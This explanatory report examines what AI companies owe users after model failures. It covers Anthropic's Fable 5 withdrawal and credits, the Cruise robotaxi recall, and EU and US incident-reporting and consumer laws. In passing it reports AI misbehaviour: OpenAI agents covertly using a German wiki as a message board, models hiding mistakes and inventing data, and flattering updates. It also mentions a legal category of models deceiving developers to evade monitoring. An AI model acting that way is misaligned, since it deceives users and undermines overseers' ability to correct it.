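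Hours before the new period was due to end on 7 July, Anthropic extended it to 12 July, as Android Authority (2026) reported. A second extension, to 19 July, gave subscribers about 23 days in total instead of 14. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Extends Claude Fable 5 Access To July 19 Amid User Backlash* reports that many welcomed the extra time but disliked the last-minute announcements. Such short notice makes it hard for businesses to plan projects that depend on the model.

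From 20 July, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its more expensive plans. People on the Pro plan and standard Team seats had to pay for each use, and received a one-time $100 credit. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* (2026) limits these credits to $2,500 per organisation. Customers had to claim the credit by 2 August and spend it by 17 September.

This credit softened a price rise rather than compensating customers for the shutdown. Anthropic gave it to people who held an eligible plan on 19 July, whether or not they had been customers in June. Someone who joined in mid-July could therefore claim $100, while someone who had lost Fable 5 in June and cancelled got no credit.

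The credit equals the price of about five months of the Pro plan. But Fable 5 costs $50 per million tokens of output, according to Happy Mag, so the credit buys at most two million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). In *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*, The Decoder doubted that the credit would last long. Anthropic has not repeated the offer for later Fable models, according to its *Claude Fable models on your plan*.

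Competition probably helped customers more than any sense of obligation did. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argues that OpenAI's rival model, GPT-5.6 Sol, forced Anthropic to abandon its plan to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions. People who are harmed by a model but aren't customers don't have this leverage.

### Why these losses were easy to repay

OpenAI had offered nothing to people who acted on GPT-4o's flattery. Anthropic found it much easier to offer credits and refunds, mainly because its users had suffered a different kind of loss.

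Anthropic's billing records showed who had paid, how much and when, so it could calculate refunds without asking customers what the model had meant to them. Nobody disputed the loss either, because it was clear whether Fable 5 was available. By contrast, OpenAI contests almost every step between its chatbot's replies and Adam Raine's death. Refunding a subscription also creates little legal risk, because it doesn't concede that the model hurt anyone.

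The Claude Code faults fitted this pattern less well. Anthropic knew who its subscribers were, but not how much worse the tool had become for each of them. It avoided having to find out by giving them all the same reset, which was quick and cheap to administer but ignored large differences in what they had lost.

Anthropic was more generous when it planned a change to its service. Earlier in 2026, when it stopped letting subscribers use their plans with outside tools such as OpenClaw, it gave each subscriber a credit equal to a month's fee and offered full refunds to those who asked. A planned change gives a company time to work out the cost and prepare an offer. O'Brien and colleagues wanted labs to prepare in the same way for emergency withdrawals before releasing a model.

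A company that compensates customers with usage also decides how much a unit of usage is worth. In June 2026 a subscriber sued Anthropic, alleging that its Max plans provided far less usage than advertised and that customers could hardly measure the difference. Creative Collaboration's *Anthropic lawsuit claims it oversold $200 Claude plans* (2026) reports that he wants refunds for subscribers. Whatever the merits of his case, a customer who receives a usage reset has to trust the company about its size, but can check the amount of a dollar refund.

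### What subscriptions cost and what failures cost

The table uses the monthly prices that Creative Collaboration gives. The third column counts the April reset as a full extra week of allowance, which is probably the most it was worth. The last column shows the subscription fee for the 18 full days that Fable 5 was unavailable.

| Plan | Monthly price | One week of allowance | 18 days of subscription |
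|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | $4.60 | $12 |
| Max 5x | $100 | $23 | $60 |
| Max 20x | $200 | $46 | $120 |

The last column overstates the service subscribers lost, since they could still use every other Claude model, but it greatly understates some subscribers' business losses. If a developer who costs an employer $75 an hour spends two working days fixing code that Claude Code got wrong, the employer loses $1,200, which is 26 times the reset's maximum value on the most expensive of these plans. Even six weeks of free service on that plan would have covered less than a quarter of the loss.

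The Fable 5 shutdown caused losses of this kind too. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes its writer's software project, which was making good progress and stopped when the model became unavailable. Anthropic's older models were much less accurate at the task.

### What the contracts leave out

Customers can rarely recover such losses under their contracts. The consumer terms that ConductAtlas reproduces let customers who cancel keep access until the end of the paid period, but give no refund. That is fair when a customer changes their mind, but continued access helps much less when the model they paid for is no longer available.

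Customers have even weaker rights when access is free. Anthropic's *Promotion terms* for one subscription offer allow the company to change, suspend or end the offer at any time. If similar terms covered Fable 5's introductory period, subscribers had no right to the days they lost in June, and Anthropic gave the extra days in July voluntarily.

Business customers often have a service-level agreement, which gives them credits if the service is available for less than a promised share of the time. Tech Jacks Solutions warns that standard agreements almost never cover government-ordered shutdowns. Many contracts also have a force majeure clause, which excuses a supplier when events outside its control stop it from performing. A company in Anthropic's position could rely on such a clause after the June order, but could hardly do so after a bug of its own making.

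Business software contracts commonly exclude lost profits and limit total liability to about what the customer paid over the previous year, even when the supplier is at fault. For a customer who pays $200 a month, the limit would be $2,400, however much a failed project had cost. Suppliers can reasonably argue that they don't know whether a customer is using a $200 subscription to tidy a hobby project or to run a factory, and that they would have to charge everyone more to insure against the worst case. This argument is weaker when the supplier knew about a fault and didn't tell the customer, who could otherwise have avoided the loss easily.

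Large customers can negotiate better terms, and the shutdown gave them a reason to do so, though it may also give them new duties. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. With such checks, Anthropic might have kept Fable 5 running for Americans, but it would have had to collect sensitive information about every user, and its foreign customers would still have lost the model.

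## The Cruise robotaxi recall and how recall law works

When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off Claude Fable 5, it apparently did not require the company to notify or repay customers. American recall law requires more of companies that make cars, household goods and medical devices, and it has already covered a flaw in an AI system's behaviour. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 cars.

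### How the car came to drag someone

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal and threw her into the next lane, in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to work out what the robotaxi had done, and later published a redacted version of the analysis (Cruise, 2024). The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

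- 2.9 seconds before: The Nissan hits the woman. The robotaxi has been tracking both of them, but its planning software has not considered that they might collide.
- 0.78 seconds before: She lands in the robotaxi's lane. This is the last moment at which braking could prevent contact.
- 0.25 seconds before: The robotaxi brakes.
- Impact: It hits her at about 18.6 mph.
- 1.78 seconds after: It stops with her underneath, then moves forward again and reaches 7.7 mph.
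- 8.8 seconds after: It stops for good, about 20 feet further on.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But an attentive driver would have known that the car had struck something and would not have driven on without looking.

The car drove on because of two mistakes. After a collision, its software estimated which side of the car had been hit and selected a response. A frontal collision with a person should have triggered an emergency stop, but the software had lost track of where the woman was and wrongly registered a side collision, so the car began to pull over out of traffic. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others and the software treated this as a mechanical fault, not because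 it had detected a person.

No part of the car had broken before the crash. The software pulled the car over after the collision, which is usually sensible but was dangerous in this case. In this respect the flaw is more like a chatbot's bad behaviour than a faulty airbag.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise staff knew about the dragging within hours. An engineer described it in an internal channel at 3:45 the next morning, and more than 100 employees had heard of it before the company briefed officials that day. It appears in the notes from one preparatory meeting as "the biggest issue".

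Cruise's staff nevertheless planned to play a 45-second video and wait for questions. In the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, the connection was poor, and the presenter paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise and officials did not discuss the dragging until the afternoon, when the city's transport, police and fire departments saw the whole video.

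The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, gives a harsher account. In its suspension order, California DMV (2023) says that the video Cruise showed ended at the car's first stop, and that the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. A law firm that investigated for Cruise thought staff had probably tried to play the full video, but could not establish which version they showed. On either account, Cruise's staff knew about the dragging and did not mention it.

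Cruise's failure to disclose is harder to dispute in its written reports. NHTSA required a report within a day, with details from before, during and after the crash. The paralegal who drafted it did not know about the dragging, and neither that report nor the ten-day update mentioned the dragging. Cruise added it in a third report on 3 November, after GM had pressed for a fuller account. Cruise had not hidden the dragging completely, because NHTSA had received the full video on 3 October, but a regulator should not have to watch footage to learn about the most serious part of a crash.

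Cruise also did not correct its statement to the press. Its head of communications wrote to colleagues that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press", according to a magazine investigation by Mathews (2024).

### Suspension and recall

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives as the main reasons that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Two days later, it paused driverless operations nationwide.

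Cruise had therefore kept driverless cars on the road with the flaw for more than three weeks. The day after the crash, safety and engineering staff had asked whether to ground the fleet, but the chief executive and chief operating officer replied that the data did not justify it. OpenAI, which had no permit that a regulator could revoke, withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days. Users could see the flattery themselves, whereas Cruise had to search its driving records and run simulations to estimate how often its flaw might recur.

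Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates one collision with a risk of serious injury in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was only about 5% to 40%. A single crash cannot refute the estimate, but Cruise was judging the danger of its own product and may have been too optimistic.

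Cruise filed the recall on 2 November. The recall covered the collision software in all 950 driverless units, and Cruise wrote that a car with the updated software would have stayed still on 2 October. Cruise had already installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the others before they drove without a human again.

The promise was never fully tested. According to Fortune (2024), GM announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business because of the cost and growing competition. Cruise had not yet restored its driverless service. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) cites the recall and the fact that no version of the software was still operating on public roads. It describes no test of the repair by the regulator, though NHTSA had reviewed 2,759 incident reports from Cruise, including five collisions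 with pedestrians, three of which caused injury.

### The published investigation

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and released the firm's report in January 2024. The firm interviewed 88 current and former staff and collected more than 205,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. None of the AI companies discussed so far has published anything as detailed about its decisions.

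The report's release was less voluntary than it looked. A judge at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride-hailing and driverless passenger services, had already told Cruise to attach it to a settlement motion.

Cruise apologised at the same time, writing that it was "profoundly remorseful" for the woman's injuries and for breaching the trust of regulators, the media and the public. It accepted the firm's conclusions and listed changes, including the departure of nine people. The apology was much better than xAI's for Grok's antisemitic posts, because Cruise named the people it had wronged and explained how it had wronged them. But it came almost four months after the crash, and Cruise's press statement had been incomplete since the first morning.

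Quinn Emanuel was also not fully independent. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that both Cruise and GM were its clients, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's. The firm interviewed no regulators and did not assess whether the cars were safe. Mathews found that two remote operators who saw the incident happen had lost their jobs before the firm tried to interview them. State regulators rejected calls for a separate independent investigation, according to SFist (2024).

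The firm found that the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. That conclusion now looks generous, because in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The finding and the charge can be reconciled, since the finding mainly concerned the attempts to show the video and the charge concerned the written report. Still, anyone relying only on the company's own investigation would have judged Cruise less harshly than prosecutors did.

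### Who paid whom

Three authorities penalised Cruise. The CPUC accepted a settlement on 20 June 2024 (CPUC, 2024), and Claims Journal (2024) reports that Cruise paid the maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days. NHTSA's *Consent Order* followed in September and the criminal case in November. The woman also reached a private settlement with Cruise, and Mathews gives a reported range for the amount.

| Case | Amount | Reason |
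|---|---|---|
| CPUC | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Leaving the dragging out of two reports |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | Submitting a false report |
| The injured woman | $8 million to $12 million (reported) | Settling her claim |

All three penalties were for what Cruise failed to report, not for the dragging itself. They totaled about $2.1 million, none of which went to the woman. Her settlement was roughly four to six times that amount, and it did not come through the recall.

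The legal duty to report therefore did not make Cruise candid, but it gave authorities grounds to penalize the company for withholding information. OpenAI had no comparable duty when it withdrew its GPT-4o update, so it would have faced no such penalty for publishing a vague explanation or none.

Cruise also had to report every material update to its driving software to NHTSA at 90-day intervals for at least two years. The criminal agreement required a safety compliance programme and annual reports for up to three years. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, lists Cruise's decision to publish its internal investigation among the reasons for the lenient outcome. That gives companies an incentive to publish such findings, even though plaintiffs may quote them in court.

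### What a car recall requires

A manufacturer can start a car recall itself or NHTSA can order one, though manufacturers start most of them. Under federal law, defects include those in a vehicle's "performance", so a car can be defective because of how it behaves, even if no part is broken. Once a recall begins, the manufacturer must carry out its duties in a set order.

1. The manufacturer decides that a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, and must report it to NHTSA within five working days. Cruise completed its risk estimate on Thursday 26 October and filed its report on Thursday 2 November, which was the fifth working day.
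2. It must stop selling the defective product. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023) reminded Cruise that the ban lasts until it has applied the remedy.
3. It must write to owners by first-class mail, normally within 60 days of its report, to explain the defect, the danger and how to get the remedy. If the repair isn't ready, it must send a warning first and a second letter later.
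4. It must repair the vehicle free of charge, replace it, or refund the price less depreciation. The manufacturer chooses which. The right to a free remedy ends 15 years after the first sale, and owners who had already paid for the repair can usually claim the money back.
5. It must send NHTSA eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones.

Owners therefore get a working car without having to prove that the defect harmed them. But these steps don't compensate someone injured before the recall, and a pedestrian the car hit doesn't receive the recall letter.

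### Consumer goods and medical devices

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees most household goods, from cots to power tools. A company must notify the CPSC within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If the company is unsure, it can normally take up to ten working days to investigate first.

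The company and the CPSC then usually negotiate a recall, although the agency can order one after a hearing. The remedy is repair, replacement or a refund, and the refund may be smaller if the buyer has had the product for a year or more. Few buyers register products such as toasters, so the company often has to rely on press releases, shop notices and retailers' purchase records to reach them.

For medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts recalls by danger:

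- Class I means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.
- Class II means that the device may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that serious harm is only a remote possibility.
- Class III means that harm is unlikely.

A company that corrects or removes a medical device to reduce a health risk must generally report this to the FDA within ten working days. Most device recalls are voluntary, but the FDA can order one when a device is likely to cause serious harm or death. A software correction can count as a recall even if the device stays in the hospital.

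The classes would be useful for chatbots, because a version that invents a harmless fact and one that encourages suicide call for different responses. The FDA can also order a company to notify doctors and patients. Notification matters because correcting software that has misread scans does not correct the diagnoses doctors have already made from its readings. Somebody has to contact those patients, just as somebody would have to contact a person who had stopped taking medication because a chatbot encouraged it.

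### How many recalled products get fixed

The US Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that roughly a third of recalled cars went unrepaired. The repair is free, but an owner has to open the recall letter, take the car to a dealer and do without it for a while. Second-hand buyers may never get the letter.

Recalls of household goods are much less effective once people have taken the products home. At a 2017 workshop, the CPSC reported that companies had corrected about 65% of recalled products overall, but only about 6% of those already in consumers' hands. The overall figure is higher mainly because companies can easily retrieve stock from warehouses and shops. The low 6% rate probably overstates the remaining danger, since some people throw away cheap recalled products without telling anyone. Both sets of figures are old, but they show how hard it is to retrieve products after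 they are sold.

A 2025 research letter in JAMA Health Forum, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. The most common problem was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. Recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical testing.

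These numbers show that regulators already treat a wrong output from software as grounds for a recall. The early recalls also suggest that some faults appear only once a product is in ordinary use, as happened with GPT-4o. The numbers don't show that AI caused the faults, because a device that contains AI can also fail mechanically. They also don't show how many hospitals installed a correction, because they count only recalls.

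### A recall with nobody to notify

Cruise or GM owned every car, so Cruise had none of the usual trouble reaching owners. Cruise wrote in its recall report that there were "no owners or dealers to notify", and it could meet its legal duties without sending any letters.

In an earlier recall, Cruise finished such a repair before the recall formally began. The company had found that its software could misjudge the movement of long, jointed vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* records that all affected cars had the fix by 25 March 2023, and NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2023) records that Cruise reported the recall on 4 April. A third recall came closer still to withdrawing an AI model version. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) identifies the defective product as every version of the driving software from before 14 May 2024.

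Published model weights, such as those of Google's Gemma, are harder to recall than cars. But a company that hosts a chatbot controls every copy of it, as Cruise did with its robotaxis, so it can replace a flawed version for all users at once. Ordinary car recalls often leave some cars unrepaired years later.

This speed removes the main reason for recall notices, which is to get owners to bring in a product that is still dangerous. If Congress extended the car rules to hosted chatbots unchanged, a company could argue, as Cruise did, that it had nobody to notify, because users of a chatbot like ChatGPT don't own the model. Under that reading, OpenAI could have complied fully with recall law when it withdrew its flattering update, even if it told none of the affected users.

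Car recall law provides for notice to owners, not passengers. This gap hardly mattered for Cruise's passengers, because someone who had taken an uneventful ride in September faced no continuing danger from it. But a chatbot's user may still act on an old answer after the company has replaced the model, so a notice would have to go to people who had used the faulty version, including those who no longer used the product. The general duty to warn after a sale may fill part of this gap.

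Replacing a version also doesn't compensate the people it harmed. Recall law mostly leaves compensation to the courts and private settlements. NHTSA's consent order with Cruise expressly gives third parties no rights, and the injured woman had to pursue her own claim. She had video evidence and an obvious physical injury. People harmed by a chatbot often have neither, so a recall without compensation would leave more of their harm unremedied.

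### Where the likeness breaks down

The injury in the Cruise case was physical. Exponent could time the car's movements to a hundredth of a second, and nobody had to ask what the woman had believed or decided. A chatbot usually harms people through words, which a user has to accept and act on. OpenAI's dispute with the Raines over what caused their son's death shows how hard such harm is to trace. A regulator that ordered a company to withdraw a model because of the model's output might also face a First Amendment challenge.

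People also agree less about what a chatbot should do than about what a car should do. Nobody thinks a car should keep driving with a person underneath it, but people disagree about how warm or agreeable a chatbot should be, and many GPT-4o users wanted back much of what others blamed for harm. Car law also relies on judgement, which narrows this difference, because regulators can treat an unreasonable risk as a defect even when no written rule covers it. An AI medical device can be judged against its stated purpose, but a general chatbot has no single purpose. The nearest thing to a specification is often the company's own rules for the chatbot's behaviour, which the company can rewrite.

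Chatbots also give different answers to different people, and sometimes to the same person. Cruise could replay its crash in simulation and conclude that the updated car would have stayed still. A chatbot company would have to repeat a dangerous conversation many times and measure how often the new version failed. Even a good result would not guarantee a safe answer next time.

That does not rule out a recall, since Cruise's flaw was also in every car and rarely appeared. A regulator could likewise set a limit on how often a model may fail. The limit would have to be very strict for a popular chatbot. If a model gave life-threatening advice once in every 100 million conversations, and 500 million users each had one conversation a week, it would give such advice about five times a week.

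Cruise knew on the night of the crash that its car had hit one woman, and where. A chatbot company would have to search its users' conversations to find five people its model had harmed. That search would raise privacy problems, and the company might still not recognise them as having been harmed.

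## What the law already requires after a model is withdrawn

American recall law covered the software in Cruise's cars, but no such law covers chatbots. But by December 2026, the European Union, California and New York had all passed laws that can require an AI company to tell or pay someone when its product goes wrong. Some require a report to a regulator, some protect customers, and one lets injured people claim compensation. Most of these duties did not yet apply in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

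### What "recall" means in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer AI in the Union, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under the Act, a withdrawal stops a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall retrieves a system from its "deployers", takes it out of service or disables it. OpenAI's rollback resembles a recall because the company disabled a version already in use. But deployers are organisations and professionals, not people who use a chatbot privately, and the definition of a recall includes neither notice nor a remedy.

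The Act requires companies to correct faults mainly in high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A general chatbot is not normally high-risk. A provider that has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and tell the authorities.

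Even for high-risk systems, these duties have not yet begun. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duty to report serious incidents in high-risk systems starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but it probably has little effect until the rules on which systems are high-risk also apply.

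### The Commission's power to order a withdrawal

Companies that make general-purpose models, including those behind the main chatbots, have had other duties since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, to the European Commission's AI Office. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) confirms that this duty is separate from the one for high-risk systems.

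The Act requires these reports "without undue delay". A voluntary EU code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to someone's health. OpenAI has signed the code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The reports go to regulators, so users may never see them.

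The Commission has also been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and require its provider to reduce a serious systemic risk. Where necessary, it can order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act does not explain how to recall a model, and nobody could recall published weights such as Gemma's. The Act also does not require the provider to notify or compensate users after such an order.

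The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside very large online platforms, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The AI Office can therefore examine both the model and the product, which is important because a fault may lie outside the model. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on the code that assembled its instructions, and Anthropic traced Claude Code's decline to the software around the model.

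### A new ban that covers some of Grok's images

The clearest new duty to repair a general chatbot took effect on 2 December 2026, when the EU banned companies from offering AI systems that generate sexual abuse images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

The ban covers tools intended to produce such images. It also covers other tools if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives examples of safeguards, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its output and letting people report images. A provider must also respond when users get round its safeguards. xAI's defence that users deliberately evaded Grok's restrictions would therefore not be enough if the company had failed to correct a known weakness.

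The ban on intimate images of adults covers only pictures that expose intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity. An image of a real woman in a bikini she never wore may fall outside the ban, although X restricted edits of this kind in January. The ban leaves compensation to national law and does not require a company to find and notify the people depicted.

### Incident reports in California and New York

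California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

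The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) covers four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

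A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few specified things, such as helping to make a chemical weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026). Lawmakers amended it in March 2026 to follow California's law more closely, but kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The Act also requires a company to report an incident it reasonably believes has happened, whereas California requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered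 down AI regs* (2025). New York's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them.

Neither state requires a company to withdraw a model after an incident, or to tell the people it harmed.

### Would OpenAI have had to report the flattery update?

Suppose OpenAI released the April 2025 update today, in a model large enough for all these laws to apply, and withdrew it after five days. The table applies each definition to what the public knew about the update at the time.

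| Law | What must have happened | Would OpenAI have to report? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The system directly or indirectly led to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Only if it learned of such harm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The same, in a high-risk system | No, because ChatGPT is not normally high-risk |
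| California's SB 53 | One of the four critical safety incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California, or a reasonable belief that it happened | No |

Under European law, ChatGPT's praise for a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication would not be a serious incident on its own. If a real user had become seriously ill after such praise, the update might have "indirectly" led to the harm, and OpenAI would have had to report it once it knew.

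OpenAI might never have found out, because at the time it was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. When companies have to report only the harm they know about, those that do not look for it have the least to report. The European code reduces this problem with a provision that companies should look for incidents in outside sources such as news reports.

The American definitions do not fit flattery. A delusion is not a bodily injury, and even if the update had contributed to several suicides, OpenAI could argue that it had not lost control of the model, because the model was behaving as trained. The deaths would not count as a catastrophe either, because California's list of qualifying conduct does not include flattery.

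Lee Luda's leaks of private messages and Grok's sexual images would fit the European category of fundamental rights fairly well, because EU law protects personal data. Gemma's false accusation against Senator Blackburn is a more doubtful fit, and the Claude Code faults would not count anywhere.

The laws have also influenced which risks companies examine before an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI removed mass manipulation from the risks it assessed before a release. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its legal duties, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four main risks. The European code also treats it as a systemic risk. It is unclear whether OpenAI would apply this category to accidental flattery, since "manipulation" suggests a deliberate attempt to influence people.

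### OpenAI's voluntary reports

After a dispute over a fault it had not disclosed, OpenAI began to disclose some faults that the law does not cover. The dispute concerned a group of its AI agents that had taken over a German wiki earlier in 2026 and used it as a message board. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) writes that the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and cites a watchdog's view that American transparency laws would not cover such an event.

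OpenAI argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had already signed the European code. The objection is only partly fair, because the code mainly concerns serious harm, and a model can behave in a worrying way without hurting anyone.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how it will track, investigate and disclose misalignment. It also released six reports on behaviour it had observed over the previous six months. This behaviour included hiding mistakes and making up data, according to Constantin (2026) in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*. OpenAI also introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally, as Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new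 safety incidents*.

These reports cover ordinary dishonesty that California's law omits. A model that hides a programming error from a customer may cause expensive damage, but the law counts deception only when the model deceives its developer and increases a catastrophic risk. Publishing such cases also lets other companies test their own models for the same fault.

OpenAI decides which behaviour to report, so outsiders cannot tell what it left out. A public report also does not warn the particular customer whose project contains invented data, who would need a right to direct notice. OpenAI's governance framework has more legal force than these reports, because California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

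### Direct notice to consumers

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires a company that recalls a dangerous consumer product to directly contact every affected consumer it can identify, without undue delay. If it cannot reach them all, it must publicise the recall as widely as possible. The regulation has applied since 13 December 2024, according to SZA's *Die neue EU Produktsicherheitsverordnung und Produkthaftungsrichtlinie* (2024).

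The regulation also requires the notice to have the heading "Product safety recall", describe the danger and tell consumers what to do. The company may not downplay the risk with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". OpenAI's two blog posts about flattery would not have met these requirements.

The company must normally let consumers choose between at least two of three remedies, which are repair, replacement and refund. It may offer just one if the others would be impossible or disproportionately expensive. In an American car recall, by contrast, the manufacturer chooses the remedy.

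It is uncertain whether these rules cover a chatbot. The regulation defines a product as any "item", paid or free, that consumers are likely to use, including one supplied as part of a service. The AI Act's preamble describes the regulation as a safety net for AI related to products that are not high-risk. When companies assess a product's safety, they must consider its ability to learn and change.

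But "item" suggests a physical object, and it makes little sense to get a hosted service back from consumers. EU lawmakers expressly included software in their new liability rules and could have done the same here. A talking toy that contains a chatbot is clearly a product, but it is much less clear whether ChatGPT in a browser is one.

If the regulation covered ChatGPT, direct notice would be its most valuable part, since OpenAI could have messaged the affected accounts. A choice of remedies would help less, because OpenAI had already repaired the service and most users had no payment to refund.

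### Faulty and worsened services

The EU's Digital Content Directive applies to online services more clearly. National laws based on it have protected consumers since January 2022. The directive covers people who pay for a service and many who instead provide personal data that the company uses for its own purposes. People who use a chatbot for free may therefore have rights if the company trains its models on their conversations.

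A service must match the contract and work as well as consumers can reasonably expect. If it does not, the company must fix it free of charge within a reasonable time. If the company does not, the consumer can get a price reduction for the affected period, or cancel if the fault is more than minor. In a dispute over a subscription, the company must prove that the service met these requirements.

OpenAI replaced the flattering update within days, so most users could probably have claimed nothing more under these rules. The Claude Code faults lasted longer. At least one affected the tool on about 41 days in March and April 2026. Suppose a court found that this was too long, and that the tool had been worth 10% less. A consumer on a $100 monthly plan would then be owed

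$100 × 10% × 41/30 ≈ $14.

The usage reset Anthropic gave such subscribers was worth up to about $23, so it might have covered this reduction. If the court instead accepted the 47% decline one security firm measured, the reduction would be about $64. But the directive protects only consumers, and many Claude Code customers use it for work.

The directive also limits changes that make a service worse. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service more than slightly, the company must give reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer then has 30 days to cancel and get back any fee paid for the remaining period.

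OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 would be a good test of these rules. The company gave European subscribers no useful warning. Those who relied on the model could argue that the service had become worse for them, while OpenAI could reply that GPT-5 was better overall. A court would have to decide whether a chatbot's warmth is a feature customers can reasonably expect to keep.

A right to cancel is a poor remedy for someone who wants a particular version back. The directive partly allows for this, because consumers lose the right to cancel if the company lets them keep the unchanged service at no extra cost. Luka did roughly this when it returned the old Replika to established users. The directive leaves it to national law to decide compensation for harm caused by a faulty service.

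### Compensation under the new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025). It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, but the EU has corrected it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

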